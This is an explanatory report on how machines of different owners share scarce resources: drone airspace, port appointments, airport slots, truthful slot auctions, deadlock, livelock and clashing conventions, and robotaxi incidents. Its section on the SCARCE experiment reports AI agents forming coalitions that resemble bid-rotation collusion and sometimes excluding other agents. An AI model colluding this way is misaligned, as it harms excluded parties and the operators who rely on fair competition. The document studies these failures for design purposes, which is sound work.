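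Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace over two Texas towns in January and February 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace. By June, Flytrex was reporting nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month with other operators, according to its press release *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026). The companies report no airspace conflicts, according to DRONELIFE (2026). This is good evidence that competitors' software can keep drones apart, but a count of conflicts doesn't show whose drones took the detours, so it can't show whether the burden is fair.

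An operator could shift that burden by filing a block for ten minutes when its drone needs four, or by filing flights for lunch orders it expects but hasn't received. Conformance monitoring detects a drone that leaves its block but not a block that is too large. It also gives honest operators a reason to file generous blocks, because a gust could push a drone out of a tight one. Hoarding probably isn't worth much yet, because there are few operators and all of them want regulators to see the system succeed. It would become more tempting if a popular shopping center had room for only one approach path at noon.

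A reservation's usefulness also depends on whether drones can change course later. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree about how much to rely on planning ahead versus adjusting in flight.

Operators could also negotiate instead of always favoring whoever filed first. In *Negotiation Model for Cooperative Operations in Upper Class E Airspace*, Xue, Ishihara and Lee propose a method based on Rubinstein's alternating offers for aircraft that fly far above ordinary traffic. In their main simulation, two aircraft negotiate from 43 to 13 minutes before a predicted conflict. Each new proposal must accept a minimum share of the burden the proposer would bear if it alone avoided the other aircraft, and this minimum rises steadily from zero to 100% over the 30 minutes. An operator that replies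 after three minutes must concede another 10 percentage points, and one that takes six must concede another 20. This discourages stalling, which a fixed concession per round would reward.

The weak point is that each operator measures its own cost. In the main simulation, both operators report a cost equal to the fourth root of their deviation from their original plan, where a deviation of 1 means avoiding the other aircraft without its help. A deviation of 6.25% then counts as a 50% concession. Xue and colleagues expect operators to base these curves on real business costs, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees this unless operators share private information.

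### Truck appointments at ports

Container terminals use appointments to spread trucks over the day. In the Hapag-Lloyd case, appointments sometimes vanished while a trucking company's employee was still entering the details. A company that has lost appointments this way has good reason to book more than it needs.

Suppose a terminal has 100 appointments and ten companies each have ten containers to return, so there are exactly enough appointments. If each company tries to book 13 to be safe, the first seven get 13 each, the eighth gets the last nine, and the other two get none. The trucks return 79 containers, and 21 appointments go unused while 21 containers wait. The two companies that got nothing will probably book earlier next time and ask for more.

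Appointments often go unused. In October 2021, during the pandemic backlog, the head of the Port of Los Angeles, Gene Seroka, said that about 30% of truck appointments went unused each day. Not all of this was hoarding, since a company may find that it has no driver or trailer when the time comes, but the terminal's records look the same in both cases.

At Port Botany in Sydney, trucking companies and terminals have both faced penalties since 2011. A trucking company pays if its truck misses its appointment, and the terminal pays if it takes too long to serve a truck that arrived on time. With only a no-show fee, a terminal could overbook, keep everyone waiting and still collect from latecomers. A supermarket could adopt the same rule for its bay, because sensors can record when the van arrives and when the robot comes out.

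### Airport slots and nearly empty planes

Airlines at crowded airports need slots to take off and land, and a coordinator usually assigns these for a whole season. Under the European rules, an airline that uses at least 80% of a series of slots can keep the series for the next equivalent season; otherwise the slots go back into a pool. This "use it or lose it" rule is meant to discourage no-shows, but a flight counts as use even if it carries no passengers.

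When demand collapsed in early 2020, some airlines flew nearly empty planes to keep their slots, until the EU suspended the rule that March. It returned with a lower threshold of 50% for the winter of 2021–22. Lufthansa said its group would still have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter. The European Commission disputed that the rule forced airlines to do this, since they could also apply for exemptions.

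The same could happen at the loading bay. Suppose a carrier has a standing 10:00 slot on 300 days a year and must use it on 240 to keep it, but has only 220 deliveries. It can make up the other 20 by sending an empty van, which at €3 a trip costs €60. The carrier will do this if keeping the slot is worth more than €60, and each empty van will block a supplier with food to deliver. The supermarket could require every van to unload an order, though a carrier might then split one delivery into two.

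Use-it-or-lose-it rules also protect airlines that already hold slots. EU rules offer newcomers half of the pool of unallocated slots, but at the busiest airports the pool contains few slots at attractive times, so some airlines buy slots from others. In 2016 Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair of slots at London Heathrow, although airlines originally receive slots for free.

### Two slots and three vans

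Selling slots to the highest bidder would give them to the vans that need them most, if the bids were honest. Suppose the supermarket's bay has two slots this morning and three vans want one each:

- Van A can use either slot, which is worth €10 to its owner.
- Van B can use only the first slot, which is worth €8.
- Van C can use only the second slot, which is worth €3.

The store sells each slot just before it starts. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. When there is only one slot to sell, bidders do best under this rule by bidding what the slot is worth to them. If all three bid honestly, A wins the first slot and pays €8. C then gets the second slot for free because nobody else wants it.

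But A can do better by pretending to arrive late. B then gets the first slot for free, and A wins the second slot against C and pays only €3. The rule fails because A can choose which competitor it faces. *Online Mechanisms* (Parkes, 2007) gives an example with the same structure, in which a buyer saves money by waiting an hour for an ice cream.

The remedy is to charge A the lowest bid that would have won it any slot in its window. A bid just above €3 would have lost the first slot to B but won the second, so A pays €3 even though it gets the first slot.

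| Pricing rule | A's behavior | First slot | Second slot | A pays | A gains | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-highest bid | Honest | A | C | €8 | €2 | €13 |
| Second-highest bid | Pretends to be late | B | A | €3 | €7 | €18 |
| Lowest bid that would have won | Honest | A | C | €3 | €7 | €13 |
| Lowest bid that would have won | Pretends to be late | B | A | €3 | €7 | €18 |

The new price removes A's gain from lying. But the store can't calculate that price when A enters the bay, because C may not have bid yet, so it has to bill A after the second slot has gone.

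In the table, A's lie increases the total value from €13 to €18 because it frees the first slot for B. If the store could collect every bid before the first slot, it would give that slot to B and the second to A. VCG payments would then keep all three honest, with A and B paying €3 each. But a store that sells slots during the morning has to decide on the first one without knowing who will want the second.

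### What truthful slot prices can guarantee

*Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods* (Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2005) gives a rule for a store in this position. The store gives each slot to the highest bidder present that hasn't had one yet, and charges the lowest winning bid, as above. Each bidder does best by reporting its value, arrival and departure truthfully, and the rule always achieves at least half the total value that a planner who knew every future bid could.

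The proof of the second part starts with a van that the perfect planner would serve but this rule doesn't. When the planner would have served it, that van was present and had no slot, so the rule must have chosen a van that bid at least as much. Each van the rule serves can account for at most two of the planner's vans, itself and one that the rule left unserved, so the planner's total is at most twice the rule's.

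In the example, the rule achieves €13 of a possible €18, or 72%. It does worse if C is absent and B's value rises to €9.99, because it still gives the first slot to A and leaves the second empty, for a total of €10 instead of €19.99. Hajiaghayi and colleagues also proved that no truthful rule can guarantee more than half of the possible value unless it makes random choices. According to Parkes, a rule that ignores truthfulness can guarantee about 62%. That figure assumes honest bids, so the store could not count on it with selfish carriers.

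The result assumes that a van may claim to arrive later or leave earlier than it really can, but not the reverse. Claims of an early arrival would be harmless under this rule anyway, because the van would either win a slot that it can't use because it hasn't arrived yet, or lose that slot to a higher bid and gain nothing.

A van can lower its price by claiming that it can leave later than it really can. Suppose A is absent, and B and van D both need the first slot. D bids €6, so an honest B wins the slot and pays €6. If B claims that it could also wait for the second slot, where C bids €3, it still wins the first. But its price falls to €3, because any bid just above €3 would now have won it one of the two slots. Parkes shows that if vans can freely exaggerate how long they can stay, no truthful rule without randomness can guarantee any fixed share of the possible value.

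A computing center can prevent this lie by running a job early and holding back the results until the claimed departure time. A store can't hold back an unloading. It could make every van stay until the end of its claimed window, but at €2 a minute, ten extra minutes would cost an honest A more than the slot is worth. The best available substitute for a loading bay may be a fine for vans that leave well before their claimed departure time.

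Slots of equal length that start at fixed times are also a simplifying assumption. If vans can arrive at any moment, the guarantee falls to one fifth of the best total, and the rule must be able to interrupt a job when a more valuable one arrives. The interrupted job then has to start over. On a computer this wastes some processing time, but at the bay it would mean sending away a van with three of its six crates unloaded.

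### Auctions, karma and penalties

Bidding could also settle encounters that nobody has booked. *Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (Corbin, Li and Rogers, 2026) describes a method in which robots on a collision course bid for "avoidance credits" under a VCG payment rule. The credits add up to 1. If two robots meet and one wins 0.8 credits, it makes 20% of the correction needed to avoid a collision, and the other makes 80%. The method worked on small real robots, but it requires robots to bid before they know how large the total correction will be.

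The usual objection to auctions is that they measure urgency by willingness to pay. Suppose a supermarket chain would lose €10 if its van had to wait on an ordinary day, while a small bakery would lose €1 on most days and €8 when its bread is about to miss the breakfast trade. The chain wins every auction, even on the bakery's worst day. This minimises the total money lost, but the bakery may reasonably object if the auction is for a public road. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* discusses such concerns for auctioned crossings.

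 The paper, *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024), builds on Vasirani and Ossowski's design.

Karma systems replace money with credits that nobody can buy. Corbin and colleagues mention them as an alternative for robots that meet repeatedly. In a simple version, every carrier starts with the same number of credits, both sides bid credits for a contested slot, and the winner pays the loser. The bakery can give way on most days and save the credits it earns for days when the bread is late. On such a day, the chain's van loses €10 by waiting and the bakery saves €8, so the total value is €2 lower than in the auction, but the bakery isn't always last.

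If karma gives every company equal credits, a furniture company gets as much priority over a year as a supplier of hospital blood, although the blood is urgent far more often. A carrier that has spent its credits could register a new company to get a fresh starting balance. It could also send an idle van to a busy bay just to collect credits for giving way. Like the threat to stop trading, credits have little effect on a carrier that won't come back.

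Penalties make people careful about booking a slot, but don't decide who gets it. Like the fee for breaching a delivery contract, a no-show fee should ideally equal the harm, which here is what the empty slot would have been worth to another carrier. A higher fee mostly punishes honest carriers whose vans get stuck in traffic. A large carrier can absorb such fees and keep overbooking, while a small one may stop booking popular times. Penalties also work only for what the store can observe, and sensors can detect a late van but not a false claim that its load is urgent.

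For the supermarket, the cheapest protection is probably to accept one reservation per order number and charge a small deposit, refunded if the carrier cancels early. This prevents the triple booking at the start without anyone having to estimate what a slot is worth. An auction is worthwhile only if the bay is often full and carriers' waiting costs differ a lot.

### AI agents bidding for computer time

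*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, October 2026) shows how AI agents behave when they have to share a single resource. In the experiment, five agents each try to rebuild a computer program from its executable file and documentation.

The agents can run and test code only on one shared machine, which serves one agent at a time. In the standard setup, each agent works through up to four tasks in a row, with 25 minutes per task and a budget of 1,000 credits.

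To get time on the machine, each agent states the queue position it wants, how long it needs, its bid and its reasons. The agents can then exchange private messages before each one votes on the order, times and payments. A scheduler grants access based on the votes. Waiting in the queue uses up an agent's 25 minutes, but negotiating doesn't. Under the instructions, bids are the main criterion, and agents must keep their remaining budget and time secret. A cap on each request stops any agent from booking the machine for the whole run.

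Kumar and colleagues tested eight models and used other AI models to classify the behavior in more than 1,500 records. They studied urgency by giving agents deadlines ranging from 10 to 25 minutes. The table shows the results for the model GLM-5.3.

| Task | Average bid, urgent agents | Average bid, relaxed agents | Time requested, urgent | Time requested, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 46 | 92 s | 70 s |
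| 2 | 131 | 39 | 78 s | 72 s |
| 3 | 70 | 225 | 70 s | 131 s |
| 4 | 219 | 236 | 89 s | 125 s |

At first, agents close to their deadline bid two to three times as much as the others, as an auction designer would hope. On later tasks they bid less than the agents with more time. Judging by the records, some of them seem to have concluded they couldn't finish in time and stopped competing. A low bid can therefore come from an agent with plenty of time or from one that has given up.

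Extra wealth helped GLM-5.3 only for a while. One agent started with 500 more credits than the rest. It won first place in 45% of rounds while it had over two thirds of its budget left, but in only 11% once it had less than a third. An even split among the five agents would be 20%. The advantage lasted longer with some other models, so this result doesn't fully answer the objection about wealth. The credits also ran out, whereas a large carrier has new income every month.

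The agents also made deals without being asked. In 27% of GLM-5.3's rounds, agents formed coalitions, such as a standing agreement to take turns, and in 18% they returned favors or promised to. Both figures fell to zero when the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. One agent gave up a better position to keep an old promise, writing that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". For three of the models, coalitions shut out other agents with similar needs in 2% to 6% of rounds. The older and cheaper models did little of this and mostly let the shortest job go first.

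Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether these deals helped or hurt the agents' work overall, and they didn't compare the results with those of a central scheduler. They point out that taking turns resembles bid rotation, a form of collusion in which supposed competitors decide in advance who will win.

The voting made exclusion easier because a coalition could rank an agent lower than its bid would have placed it. If the supermarket's software awarded slots by bids alone, two carriers could still keep the price low by taking turns instead of bidding against each other, but they couldn't keep out a third carrier that bid more. The truthful prices for the three vans wouldn't prevent such a deal, since they remove only the gain a van can make by lying on its own. If B agreed to stay away, A would get the first slot for nothing instead of €3 and could share the saving with B.

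## Deadlock and clashing conventions between honest machines

Two carriers that take turns to keep the price low both profit from the arrangement. But machines can also block each other when every message is true and no owner is seeking an advantage. These failures take three main forms:

- **Deadlock:** each machine waits for something another one holds, so they all stand still.
- **Livelock:** the machines keep adjusting to each other but none makes progress, like two people in a hallway who keep stepping to the same side.
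- **Miscoordination:** each machine makes a move that would fit a good joint plan, but they aren't following the same plan.

Exploitation differs from all three because somebody gains from it. If the van and the store's robot block each other for twenty minutes, the carrier loses €40 and the store €30 at the earlier rates, and nobody benefits. Rules that encourage truthfulness don't prevent this, since the machines were already honest. An outside observer may still be unable to tell such a failure from exploitation.

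### Four conditions for a deadlock

Suppose the van has delivered its crates and is ready to leave the bay through the single-lane corridor to the street, its only way out. The store's robot has taken some cardboard out to the street and is coming back through the corridor. It stops just short of the bay because the van is still there. Each machine now occupies the space the other needs and waits for the other to move, because both programs follow the sensible rule of never driving into an occupied space.

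The computer scientists Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani showed in 1971 that a deadlock like this requires four conditions at once, so removing any one of them prevents it.

| Condition | At the loading bay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one machine can use a space at a time | The corridor and the bay each have room for one machine | Build a recess where the robot can stand aside |
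| Hold and wait: a machine keeps one space while it waits for another | The van keeps the bay and the robot keeps the corridor | Let a machine start only when it has reserved every space it will need |
| No preemption: nobody can take a space away from its holder | Neither fleet manager can order the other company's machine to back out | Give one controller authority over both machines |
| Circular wait: the waiting forms a closed loop | The van waits for the robot, which waits for the van | Make all machines reserve spaces in the same order |

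A recess is the simplest remedy if the building has room for one. The store would have to pay for it, though, and the carriers would get part of the benefit.

Reserving everything in advance wastes space. The van needs the corridor for 20 seconds on the way in and 20 seconds on the way out. If it has to hold the corridor for its entire ten-minute stay, it keeps other machines out the whole time but uses the corridor for only 7% of it. Timed reservations for the two trips would avoid this, but a van that finished unloading late would miss its exit slot and again hold the bay while waiting for the corridor.

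Preemption is common in databases, where the software can cancel one of two blocked transactions, undo its changes and start it again. In the corridor, the robot could back out to the street, let the van pass and come back in. This would take about a minute and cost the store €1.50, much less than a long standstill. If both machines had the same owner, its fleet manager could order the robot to back out. With two owners, the carrier's software has no authority over the robot, and someone has to be responsible if the robot hits a pedestrian while reversing at the carrier's request.

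The companies could agree in advance that the robot backs out on request and the carrier pays for the delay. But if the carrier paid €2 for a delay that cost the store €1.50, the store would make 50 cents each time its robot got in the way. The carrier should pay no more than the delay costs, but only the store knows that amount. Making a robot back out is also much less useful halfway through a handover, as with the slot auctions that can interrupt an unloading.

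A simple way to prevent this deadlock is to have every machine reserve the bay before the corridor. The robot in the street can't reserve the bay while the van is in it, so it stays out of the corridor and the van can drive out. The same idea works for any number of spaces if they are numbered and a machine may request only a space with a higher number than any it already holds. A deadlock would require a closed loop of machines, each waiting for a space held by the next. The numbers of those spaces would have to rise at every step around the loop and still return to the first number, which is impossible.

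Reserving shared spaces in a fixed order prevents deadlock only if every fleet uses the same order. In a shopping center, one company's robots might always reserve the elevator before the basement dock, while another's always reserve the dock first. Robots from the same fleet cannot deadlock with each other over these two spaces. When the fleets meet, however, a robot from one can hold the elevator while waiting for the dock, and a robot from the other can hold the dock while waiting for the elevator.

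The landlord can publish an order for the building, but a loop of waiting machines can also span two buildings. A van may be unable to leave one store's yard because a truck occupies its next bay across the street, while the truck is waiting to enter the yard. Each site's order can be sound and still not prevent this.

Software can also look for deadlocks after they occur, as Open-RMF does when it starts a new negotiation between robots that have come to a standstill. To find the loop in the corridor, a program has to combine the fact that the van is waiting for the corridor with the fact that the robot is waiting for the bay. A fleet manager has both facts if one company owns both machines, but only one of them if the machines have different owners, because ordinary status messages don't include what a robot is waiting for. Each company would have to add that to its messages, which would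 reveal little about its business.

A remote operator can often resolve a single standstill, but relying on remote operators is a poor plan when many happen at once. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that a power cut in part of a city overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

Machines can also deadlock without reserving anything. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) describes robots that all give way to each other, and robots that freeze because they classify every forward movement as unsafe. A robot that plans for the worst move each neighbor could make avoids collisions, but it is especially likely to freeze in a crowd because it may have no permitted path.

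### Yielding to each other forever

A machine that always backs off can't hold a space indefinitely, but it may never get through either. Suppose the van and the robot enter opposite ends of the empty corridor at the same moment:

1. After 2 seconds, each detects the other and starts to back out.
2. After 4 seconds, both are outside.
3. Both wait for the fixed retry time of 5 seconds.
4. After 9 seconds, both enter again, and the cycle repeats.

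The robot and the van could do this 400 times an hour. A small difference between their retry times doesn't help. If the robot waits 5.0 seconds and the van 5.3, the van enters before it can detect the robot. Each new meeting also resets both timers, so the gap never grows. The cars that kept making and cancelling reservations at Dresner and Stone's simulated crossing had a similar problem.

Random retry times break the pattern. Suppose each machine picks a wait at random from a short list, such as 5, 10 or 15 seconds. If the picks differ, the machine with the shorter wait is well inside the corridor before the other tries, and the other stays out. If the picks are the same, both lose 4 seconds on another failed attempt and pick again.

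| Possible waits | Chance that both pick the same | Average time until one gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s only | 100% | Never |
| 5 or 10 s | 50% | 16.5 s |
| 5, 10 or 15 s | 33% | 13.7 s |
| 5, 10, 15 or 20 s | 25% | 13.8 s |
| 5 to 40 s, in steps of 5 | 12.5% | 18.8 s |

A longer list makes repeated clashes rarer but adds unnecessary waiting. It is worthwhile when more machines are at the entrance. The original Ethernet computer network doubled the range of waits after each failed attempt, up to a limit, so the range adapted to the number of computers trying to send.

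Random waits give no firm deadline, but long runs of clashes are very unlikely. With four possible waits, the chance of five clashes in a row is about one in a thousand. The method assumes that both machines pick at random. If the store's robot always waits 5 seconds, it never enters after the van. If the carrier does the same, the two machines are back in the original cycle.

*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robot encounters in tight spaces, attributes such trouble to symmetry. A "social mini-game" is an encounter in which the robots would overlap for some time whichever of their preferred routes they took, so at least one has to do something else. If a robot has an equally good route around the other, the encounter doesn't count. The survey lists doorways, hallways, intersections and blind corners as common settings, usually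 with two to four robots.

Two similar robots approaching a doorway have the same information and the same reasons to go first. They have at least two good solutions but no basis for choosing between them, so they may stop or oscillate. Chandra and colleagues measure the symmetry of an encounter by the angle between the line connecting the robots and their relative velocity, adjusted for the angle at which they approach. When this measure is near zero, the robots are competing almost equally for the same spot. People usually solve the problem by slowing down just enough to let someone else through.

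The survey also found that researchers make different assumptions about communication, cooperation and what each robot can observe, often without stating them clearly. A supermarket choosing a method from the published results therefore has to check whether the other robots in the tests behaved as a carrier's van would.

### Two good designs that fail together

A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both sides follow it. Driving on the right works as well as driving on the left, as long as everyone on the road does the same.

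Machines can develop conventions without an engineer choosing them. *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes four-legged robots that learned to reach their own goals using only a forward-facing depth camera. In simulation, up to 512 robots ran the same learned program. The researchers then put it on six real robots that did not communicate with each other. Two teams of three met on a narrow bridge and changed places safely.

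The robots learned to yield to the right when they met head-on and to pause in open space before a bottleneck. They developed these habits by training together, without anyone programming them. Programs that had trained alone could avoid obstacles but did much worse in crowds.

Another company could presumably train a fleet that yields to the left. If a robot that moves to its own right meets one that moves to its own left, both go to the same side of the hallway. Testing each fleet only against itself can't reveal this problem.

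In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (August 2026), Qi, Sun and colleagues measured what happens when vehicles with different designs meet. They simulated two vehicles that can't communicate in a passage with room for only one, plus a side pocket where either could pull over. Under plan A, one particular vehicle pulls over and the other drives through. Under plan B, they swap roles. Both plans work equally well.

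The researchers compared four kinds of vehicle. The first always follows plan A, and the second always follows plan B. The third gives priority to whichever vehicle is closer to the contested space. The fourth, the researchers' own "opinion-guided" design, leaves both plans open and chooses during the encounter. They ran each pairing 100 times, and the table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

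| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2: plan A | Vehicle 2: plan B | Vehicle 2: closer goes first | Vehicle 2: opinion-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Plan B | 0 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Closer goes first | 48 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Opinion-guided | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The zeros come from pairing different designs that each coordinate perfectly with copies of themselves. When a plan A vehicle meets a plan B vehicle, either both try to pull over or both claim the passage, depending on which vehicle follows which plan.

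The priority rule succeeded in only about half the runs against vehicles with a fixed plan, because it doesn't take into account what the other vehicle is doing. The rule requires the closer vehicle to go even if the farther one has already committed to going first.

The 76% is more surprising because both vehicles used the same rule. The failures occurred when they were almost equally close. Each vehicle measured the distances itself, and noise and delay sometimes led them to different answers. Two companies can therefore agree on a convention and still clash if it depends on comparing nearly equal measurements. The earlier rule that entering vehicles wait for leaving ones would be safer, because neither side is likely to confuse entering with leaving.

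### How the opinion-guided vehicles choose

Qi and colleagues explain their method with two identical robots that start midway between two charging bays and need one each. Each robot has a number, its "opinion". A positive number at the moment of decision sends it to the left bay, and a negative number sends it to the right. The opinions z₁ and z₂ change over time as follows:

dz₁/dt = −3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂))

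dz₂/dt = −3z₂ + 3 tanh(3(z₂ − z₁))

The first term pulls each opinion back toward zero. The second pushes the two opinions apart, and the tanh function limits how hard it can push. If z₁ is 0.001 and z₂ is −0.001, the pull on z₁ is −0.003, but the push is about +0.018. The opinion grows, and so does the push. Before long, one opinion is close to 1 and the other close to −1, so the robots go to different bays.

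If the opinions were exactly equal, the second term would be zero and the robots would stay undecided. In practice, sensor noise or tiny differences in position are enough to make the opinions differ. This breaks the tie, as random retry times do, but before the robots get in each other's way.

In the passage, an opinion-guided vehicle infers the other vehicle's opinion by comparing that vehicle's motion with the moves that would fit each plan. If the other vehicle keeps driving whatever happens, its apparent opinion stays fixed and the opinion-guided vehicle takes the opposite role. If both are flexible, small differences decide which role each one takes.

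The seven pairings that include an opinion-guided vehicle had no failures in a total of 700 runs, which is strong evidence within the simulation. In a larger test, ten vehicles drove through a network of narrow streets, and all reached their goals without a collision or deadlock. In another simulation, two robot arms sorted cubes across a shared table and succeeded in all 20 trials. When one arm always had priority, they succeeded in only 11 of 20, partly because the other arm kept waiting if the arm with priority got stuck.

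The guarantee depends on every vehicle being "rational", which here means that at each step it chooses a move that belongs to at least one acceptable joint plan. A vehicle that always insists on going first meets this condition, because it goes first in at least one acceptable plan, but a vehicle that breaks down in the passage does not.

Both vehicles also need the same list of acceptable plans and must agree on which moves belong together. Qi and colleagues compare this common knowledge to the traffic conventions that drivers learn. The two owners still have to agree on what counts as a solution, though they don't have to settle in advance who goes first. In the passage, each vehicle also has to know where the other is going, which a carrier might prefer to keep private.

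The method so far covers only two vehicles and two options. Even in the test with ten vehicles, each was assumed to meet only one other at a time. The guarantee may therefore not hold if a third van is at the entrance to the bay.

A success in the table also means only that both vehicles got through. They may not have shared the waiting fairly. The opinion-guided vehicle always gives way to one that always goes first. If the carrier's vans used this method, the store could program its robot never to wait, much as it could with Open-RMF's stubborn setting. A method that adapts to every honest partner is easy to exploit unless the owners also keep track of who has been waiting.

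Sinhmar and colleagues use related mathematics for groups of any size. Their robots stay on their planned paths and only speed up or slow down, which spreads out their arrival times at a crossing. The researchers prove that this prevents collisions, deadlock and livelock if the robots' sensors reach far enough and their motors respond quickly enough. The proof applies only when all the robots run this kind of controller, and robots that meet head-on still need a new path. Once two machines have entered the same corridor from opposite ends, changing speed can't help them get through.

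### Working with an unknown partner

A carrier's van may visit a dozen sites a day and meet a differently programmed robot at each. In 2010, Peter Stone, Gal Kaminka, Sarit Kraus and Jeffrey Rosenschein called this general problem ad hoc teamwork. They challenged researchers to build machines that can work with capable partners without agreeing on a method beforehand.

One approach is to give the van models of several kinds of partner and let it update its guess about which kind it has met as it watches. Suppose the van starts with a 50% chance that a robot is the kind that goes first. Such a robot creeps forward within two seconds 90% of the time, while a yielding robot does so 20% of the time. If the robot creeps forward, the chance that it will go first rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, and the van should probably wait. This estimate depends on how well the models fit the robot,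 and neither model covers a robot that creeps forward because its brakes are worn.

Another approach is to avoid arbitrary conventions. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a game in which two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both are paid. Nine levers pay $1 and look alike, and the tenth pays 90 cents. Two programs trained together usually settle on the same $1 lever and match every time. If one of them is then paired with a program that learned a different $1 lever, both earn nothing. Players who each pick a $1 lever at random match one time in nine and earn 11 cents on average. Programs that haven't trained together do better to choose the 90-cent lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

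Hu and colleagues found the same weakness in Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving each other hints. Programs that had trained together scored almost perfectly with each other, but often did very badly with programs that had trained separately by the same method. The researchers' remedy, called other-play, changes the training so that programs can't rely on arbitrary labels.

Left and right are interchangeable to the van and the robot, like the nine identical levers, but leaving and entering are easy to tell apart. A rule based on leaving and entering may waste a few seconds when the entering machine is in more of a hurry, just as the tenth lever pays ten cents less, but two engineers who have never spoken have a fair chance of choosing the same rule. A sign at the entrance would be even more reliable.

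### Incidents on streets and sidewalks

The best-documented collision between machines of different owners took place in West Hollywood, California, on the night of December 27, 2024. According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), the Serve robot was crossing a street when it reached the curb, backed up slightly to correct its position and started toward the ramp. A Waymo robotaxi turning right with no passenger braked hard but hit the robot at 4 miles per hour. The two machines stayed locked together for a minute before moving apart.

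When a Waymo robotaxi and a Serve robot collided, only the robotaxi was driving itself. Serve told TechCrunch that a remote supervisor was controlling its robot, as was usual at intersections, and said the collision was the first between one of its robots and a robotaxi. Waymo said that its software had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object, and that the software is programmed to be more cautious around pedestrians and children.

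A crash report that Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator almost certainly describes the same event. The copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* leaves out the day and the robot's operator, but the month, city, right turn and speed match. According to the report, the car had a green light and the robot was crossing against a steady red hand. The robot stopped in the street's leftmost lane, and the car began turning into the rightmost lane. The robot then started moving again, and the front of the car hit it.

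TechCrunch reported that neither machine was damaged, but Waymo's report lists damage to both. Waymo's report is one company's account rather than a finding of fault.

The robot's pause may have contributed to the collision. A robot that stops in the road can appear to other road users to be giving way, even if its operator is only lining it up with the ramp. If the pause was misread this way, the collision was partly due to miscoordination, but the red signal is a simpler explanation. Both companies said they had been in touch about avoiding another collision, but neither would give TechCrunch specifics about who would be liable in a more serious one.

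Robotaxis of different companies have also met in Austin, Texas. In July 2025, a passenger filmed a Tesla and a Waymo coming face to face. *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react* (Thompson, 2025) treats this as an awkward moment rather than a serious clash. In February 2026, a Tesla swerved to avoid an oncoming Waymo that appeared to cross the yellow lines, according to *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026). That account relies on a social media influencer's video and commentary, and Waymo hadn't responded.

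Stand-offs between cars of the same company are easier to find. KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes three cars that blocked a dead-end street on December 6, 2025. Two seemed to have hit each other, and the third, coming the other way, had stopped. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* adds two cases from 2024, including one in which six Waymos blocked a highway on-ramp. Banafa, an expert quoted there, blames too much caution in tight spots, where each car acts independently to stay safe.

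These cases show that machines with the same owner and design can still get stuck. Qi and colleagues argue that identical programs can make stand-offs worse, because neither car has a reason to act differently. But Waymo can change the software in all its cars. If a Waymo and a Tesla kept blocking each other, each company could change its own software in a way that clashed with the other's fix.

Conflicting accounts are a problem even when only one machine is involved. On October 26, 2026, a Starship delivery robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light, and a city bus hit it. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that the bus's human driver braked sharply and up to nine passengers were injured. The bus company alleged that the robot had left before the police arrived. Here too, one company held the data both needed.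 Starship replied that its data showed the robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes.

One collision and two filmed encounters between robotaxis are too few to estimate how often machines of different owners fail to coordinate, and a person was controlling one of the machines in the collision. Official figures don't show the rate either. Austin has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), but that total combines collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers. The federal reporting order covers crashes, and since June 2025 it has had minimum thresholds. Two vehicles that face each other for ten minutes without touching may therefore leave no public record unless someone films them.

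## Coordination failures in physical logistics and in software markets

Stock exchanges, unlike city streets, record every order, cancellation and trade, so regulators and researchers can reconstruct failures between trading programs almost second by second. Like the carrier's van and the store's robot, these programs belong to different owners and conceal their plans, but they don't have to share physical space.

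### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure among AI systems, based on the systems' goals and on whether cooperation is desirable:

- **Miscoordination:** systems with the same goal, or nearly the same goal, fail to work together. This is wider than the clash of plans in the previous section and includes deadlock and livelock.
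- **Conflict:** systems with partly different goals reach a result that at least one of them could have improved on without making the others worse off.
- **Collusion:** systems cooperate where they should compete, at somebody else's expense.

Miscoordination, conflict and collusion can all occur at the loading bay. A van and a robot miscoordinate when they both stand still in the corridor. Two companies are in conflict when they submit exaggerated bids of €32 and €38, which cost them both a good deal. Carriers collude when they take turns to keep slot prices low.

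A successful hold-up fits none of these definitions. If the store takes €8.33 of the €10 and the van accepts at once, any other split that helped the carrier would hurt the store. The hold-up becomes a conflict only when carriers respond by staying away. The definitions therefore work better for classifying wasteful results than unfair ones.

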